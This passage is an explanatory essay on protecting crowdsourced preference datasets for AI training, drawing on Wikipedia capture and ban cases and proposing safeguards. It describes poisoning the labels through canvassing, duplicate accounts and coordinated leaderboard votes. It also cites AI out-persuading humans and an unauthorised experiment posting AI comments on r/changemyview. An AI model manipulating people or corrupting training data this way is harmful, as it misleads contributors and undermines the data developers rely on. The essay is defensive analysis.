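The Foundation had investigated a group of almost 300 mainland users that had no official recognition from it. It said some people had sought trusted positions to advance an agenda at odds with open knowledge, and that outsiders could pressure others who already held such positions. Some of these positions gave access to personal information. The Foundation also said, without giving details, that some users had suffered physical harm. HKFP had earlier reported that someone in one of the group's chats suggested reporting Hong Kong editors to the city's national security police.

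The group replied that the evidence didn't support the accusations and that its members had no chance to answer them. It also accused the Foundation of ignoring the complainants' political motives. The Foundation may have had good reason to withhold evidence about people's safety, but outsiders can't judge the group's reply without it. A pool can avoid part of this problem by keeping personal data away from elected officials, which gives a hostile group one less reason to seek office.

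The Serbian case is even harder to assess. On 30 March 2026, the Foundation banned at least six people, including administrators and some of Serbian Wikipedia's most active editors. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, report that the Foundation gave no public explanation. Two Serbian magazines had criticised the edition for nationalist and pro-government bias, and most outside coverage treated the bans as action against an ultra-nationalist group.

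An experienced Serbian editor, who stayed anonymous, disputed this, saying that the six had no apparent connection and hadn't acted as a political group. They included supporters and opponents of the Serbian government, as well as people whose editing was fairly apolitical. This account comes from a single source, and Bluerasberry and colleagues had no capacity to investigate further. A board member of Wikimedia Serbia said that neither he nor the organisation knew how the bans had come about.

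The bans also complicate the comparison with Croatia. Open recruitment and formal rules may have prevented a complete takeover of Serbian Wikipedia without keeping bias out of its articles, or the edition may have changed since the 2022 interviews. Until the Foundation explains what the six did, the case is weak evidence for either view.

### The dispute over Larry Sanger's invitations

Canvassing can be hard to distinguish from ordinary recruitment, which every volunteer project needs. Larry Sanger's ban from English Wikipedia in June 2026 depended on this distinction. He had applied to start a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, which would try to widen the range of usable sources and make decisions more transparent. While editors were discussing the application, he told his social media followers about the discussion and linked to it. He also said on an Indian podcast that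 people who wanted to challenge anti-Hindu bias should join Wikipedia and his project, and "learn how to play the game".

Sanger told Bandler that he never asked his followers to take his side or even to comment. He argued that the rules allow people to recruit for a project on social media and to mention an ongoing discussion there. The ArbCom member who closed the case judged that participants generally agreed that Sanger had canvassed and was "not here to constructively build the encyclopaedia". Many of them also thought he was encouraging people to expose editors' identities. Sanger denied this, though he believes certain high-ranking Wikipedians should have to disclose theirs.

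Gustafson, the longtime editor who defended the ban in Techdirt, wrote that starting the group was not in itself an offence. In her view, outside invitations are unfair because they reach a selected audience and editors can't inspect them as they can each other's edits. A harsher critic, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*, called the whole effort an attempt to form a conservative pressure group.

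The two sides mostly agree about what Sanger posted. Even without instructions, a link mainly reaches the followers of whoever posted it, who probably share many of that person's views. But if Wikipedia's regular editors already lean one way, as Sanger believes, a strict rule against outside invitations helps preserve that lean. It would help to know how many people arrived through his link and what they did. If hardly anyone came, it would be difficult to justify an indefinite ban by the post's effect alone.

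Canvassing threatens preference pools more than it threatens Wikipedia. Suppose an opponent of harm reduction posts a link to the drug item and 15 followers join, 12 of whom choose A. The 11–9 vote for B becomes 21–14 for A. A closer could give little weight to a dozen people who repeat one argument, but a reward model trained on all 35 labels would learn the new split. The pool could let newcomers comment immediately but accept labels only from people who joined before the discussion opened. Reformers could still recruit openly between disputes.

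### Fake votes and AI-written arguments

A person without followers can open extra accounts. On Wikipedia, duplicate accounts leave a trail of written edits, but a preference label may be a single click, and identical labels are weak evidence that one person runs both accounts. Suppose any two honest contributors agree on 70% of items, independently from one item to the next. Their chance of agreeing on 20 items in a row is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. But a pool of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, so if everyone labelled the same 20 items, about 400 honest pairs would match perfectly. Moderators need other evidence, such as accounts that always work at the same times, before they accuse anyone.

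Public leaderboards for AI models have a similar weakness. Visitors vote on answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks models by those votes. Researchers have found that voters can often tell which model wrote an answer, and that a fairly small number of coordinated votes can change the rankings. Developers have a motive to manipulate the rankings because a good one is worth money. A preference pool would become a more tempting target if several large developers started to train on it.

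Assigning items at random makes coordinated voting much less effective. Suppose a group controls 40 of the 2,000 accounts in a pool. All 40 can vote on the drug item if contributors choose what to label. But if the project assigns 20 randomly chosen accounts to each item, the group will hold three or more of those 20 places on fewer than 1% of items.

Discussions need a different defence, because judging consensus by the strength of arguments reduces the value of fake votes but doesn't stop one person with a language model from supplying a dozen articulate comments in different styles. Those comments may also be very convincing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They didn't study arguments over labels,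 so the size of the effect in a pool is unknown, but there is no obvious reason why contributors or closers would be immune.

A complete ban on AI-written comments would be hard to enforce and unfair to people who need help writing in a second language. Collecting all the labels before the discussion starts would record people's initial judgments before the discussion could influence them. A pool could also limit each account to one opening statement. These measures would not stop a single persuasive but misleading comment, so someone still has to check its facts.

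### Online communities and crowdworkers

A pool might find more committed contributors by working with an existing community. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) argues that members of online communities give better feedback than crowdworkers. It defines a community as people who gather around a shared identity and norms, so a citizen-science project can qualify but ChatGPT's users as a whole don't.

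They argue that community members know the setting in which people will use a system and care about the results. Members' discussions and rules change over time, so researchers can see how preferences develop instead of asking about them only once. They also argue that a community of hundreds or even hundreds of thousands is large enough to contain real conflicts over values, but usually has some way of dealing with them.

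In one hypothetical example, members of a mental health forum disagree about which topics are harmful. After discussion, they agree to add warnings to posts about past struggles and remove posts that encourage harmful behavior. Crowdworkers rating the same posts separately could not have worked out this compromise.

Zent and colleagues ran no experiment and present this as a position to test, but they cite earlier research that found committed members less prone to fatigue and biased shortcuts than crowdworkers. That research supports the claim about careful work, but careful contributors can still be the wrong people to decide a question.

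Members of a harm-reduction forum, for example, would know a lot about what people do after an assistant refuses to help them, and could spot advice that nobody would follow. But most of them presumably joined because they already approve of harm reduction. Few parents of teenagers, or people who avoid drugs altogether, would be there to disagree, although the assistant's answers could affect them too. A dataset's organisers could ask forum members to write and criticise possible answers, then let a broader sample of the public decide whether the assistant should give those answers.

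Zent and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that discussion can amplify the voices of organisers and active members over those of people who mostly read. Open participation also lets in people who want to corrupt the data, and new rules can drive members away. Communities also have reasons to be wary. In 2025, members of r/changemyview, a debating community on Reddit, learned that AI-generated comments had been posted in their discussions as part of an unauthorised experiment. Zent and colleagues say that communities must be able to turn researchers down, and that taking part is work that researchers should pay for when appropriate.

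### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard against a skewed or captured process has drawbacks, and each can fail in a different way. Nobody has compared the safeguards on a preference pool, so the table combines lessons from these cases with inferences about pools.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open logs | Hidden changes and uneven enforcement | Less privacy for contributors | People coordinate elsewhere |
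| Identity checks | Duplicate accounts | Risk to contributors if names leak | Real people vote as a bloc |
| Quotas | Missing groups | Recruitment and personal questions | Group members disagree with each other |
| Random selection | Factions that choose their disputes | Many invitations, and pay for those who accept | Some kinds of people decline |
| Outside review | Officials who protect each other | Expert time and some loss of self-government | Reviewers make mistakes or hide their reasons |

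Open logs take the least work to run because the software creates them automatically, but they are useful only if somebody outside the ruling group reads them and has the power to act. Croatian Wikipedia's edits were public throughout its takeover, which still lasted for years.

Identity checks put contributors at the most risk. In November 2026, Russian prosecutors warned the Wikimedia Foundation that they could declare its activities in Russia "undesirable". Editors there could then face prosecution, according to Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026). A list of verified names would make those editors easier to find. A pool could have another organisation confirm that each account belongs to a different person and keep the names private, but contributors would have to trust that organisation.

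Quotas work best at the recruitment stage. Correcting an imbalance afterwards gives a few people a great deal of influence. Suppose 90 of 100 contributors are men. Weighting the labels so that men and women count equally makes each woman's label count nine times as much as a man's, and the result is only about as precise as one from 36 equally weighted people. A pool balanced by age and gender could still lean heavily towards refusals. A rule requiring agreement across opposed groups can protect a small group, but it can't supply views that nobody in the pool holds.

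Random selection can lose much of its benefit when people decline invitations. Shi and colleagues invited 500 randomly chosen editors to their survey, and 118 replied, including only one of the 27 whose editing suggested moderately conservative views. A pool that draws a panel at random should therefore publish how many people from each group declined, and pay enough that people with jobs or children can accept.

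Outside review was the only safeguard that could check Croatian Wikipedia's administrators, because they controlled everything on the site. A review can be fairly quick once it starts. The Foundation's expert began work in February 2021, and the assessment appeared that June. The Serbian bans show that a review is much less useful when nobody publishes its reasons. A pool's reviewers could state what each person did without giving names or private details, and let the accused reply before the decision. They also need to be independent of any developer that pays for the pool and would benefit from a particular ruling.

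All this work falls on a shrinking number of volunteers. English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low. Its editors restricted AI-written articles that spring, partly to save volunteers from clean-up work. Serbian Wikipedia had ten active administrators for more than 704,000 articles, and three administrators asked to give up their powers soon after the bans.

Kharazian and colleagues note that defending a project can take far more effort than attacking it, and that relatively few volunteers have the time or interest to police other people's edits. One of Croatian Wikipedia's new administrators said that fighting vandalism took time away from writing the rules the site still needed. A shortage of volunteers can also make capture easier, since a group needs to fill fewer positions to control the project.

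Payment would help, but paying for each label gives people a reason to open more accounts. A pool could instead pay moderators and closers by the hour and cap how much any contributor can earn from labelling. If it can afford only a few paid hours a week, it should start with random assignment and a cut-off date for new voters, since software can handle both at little cost. It should also give moderators fixed terms and train their replacements early, so that the power to appoint others never rests with one person.
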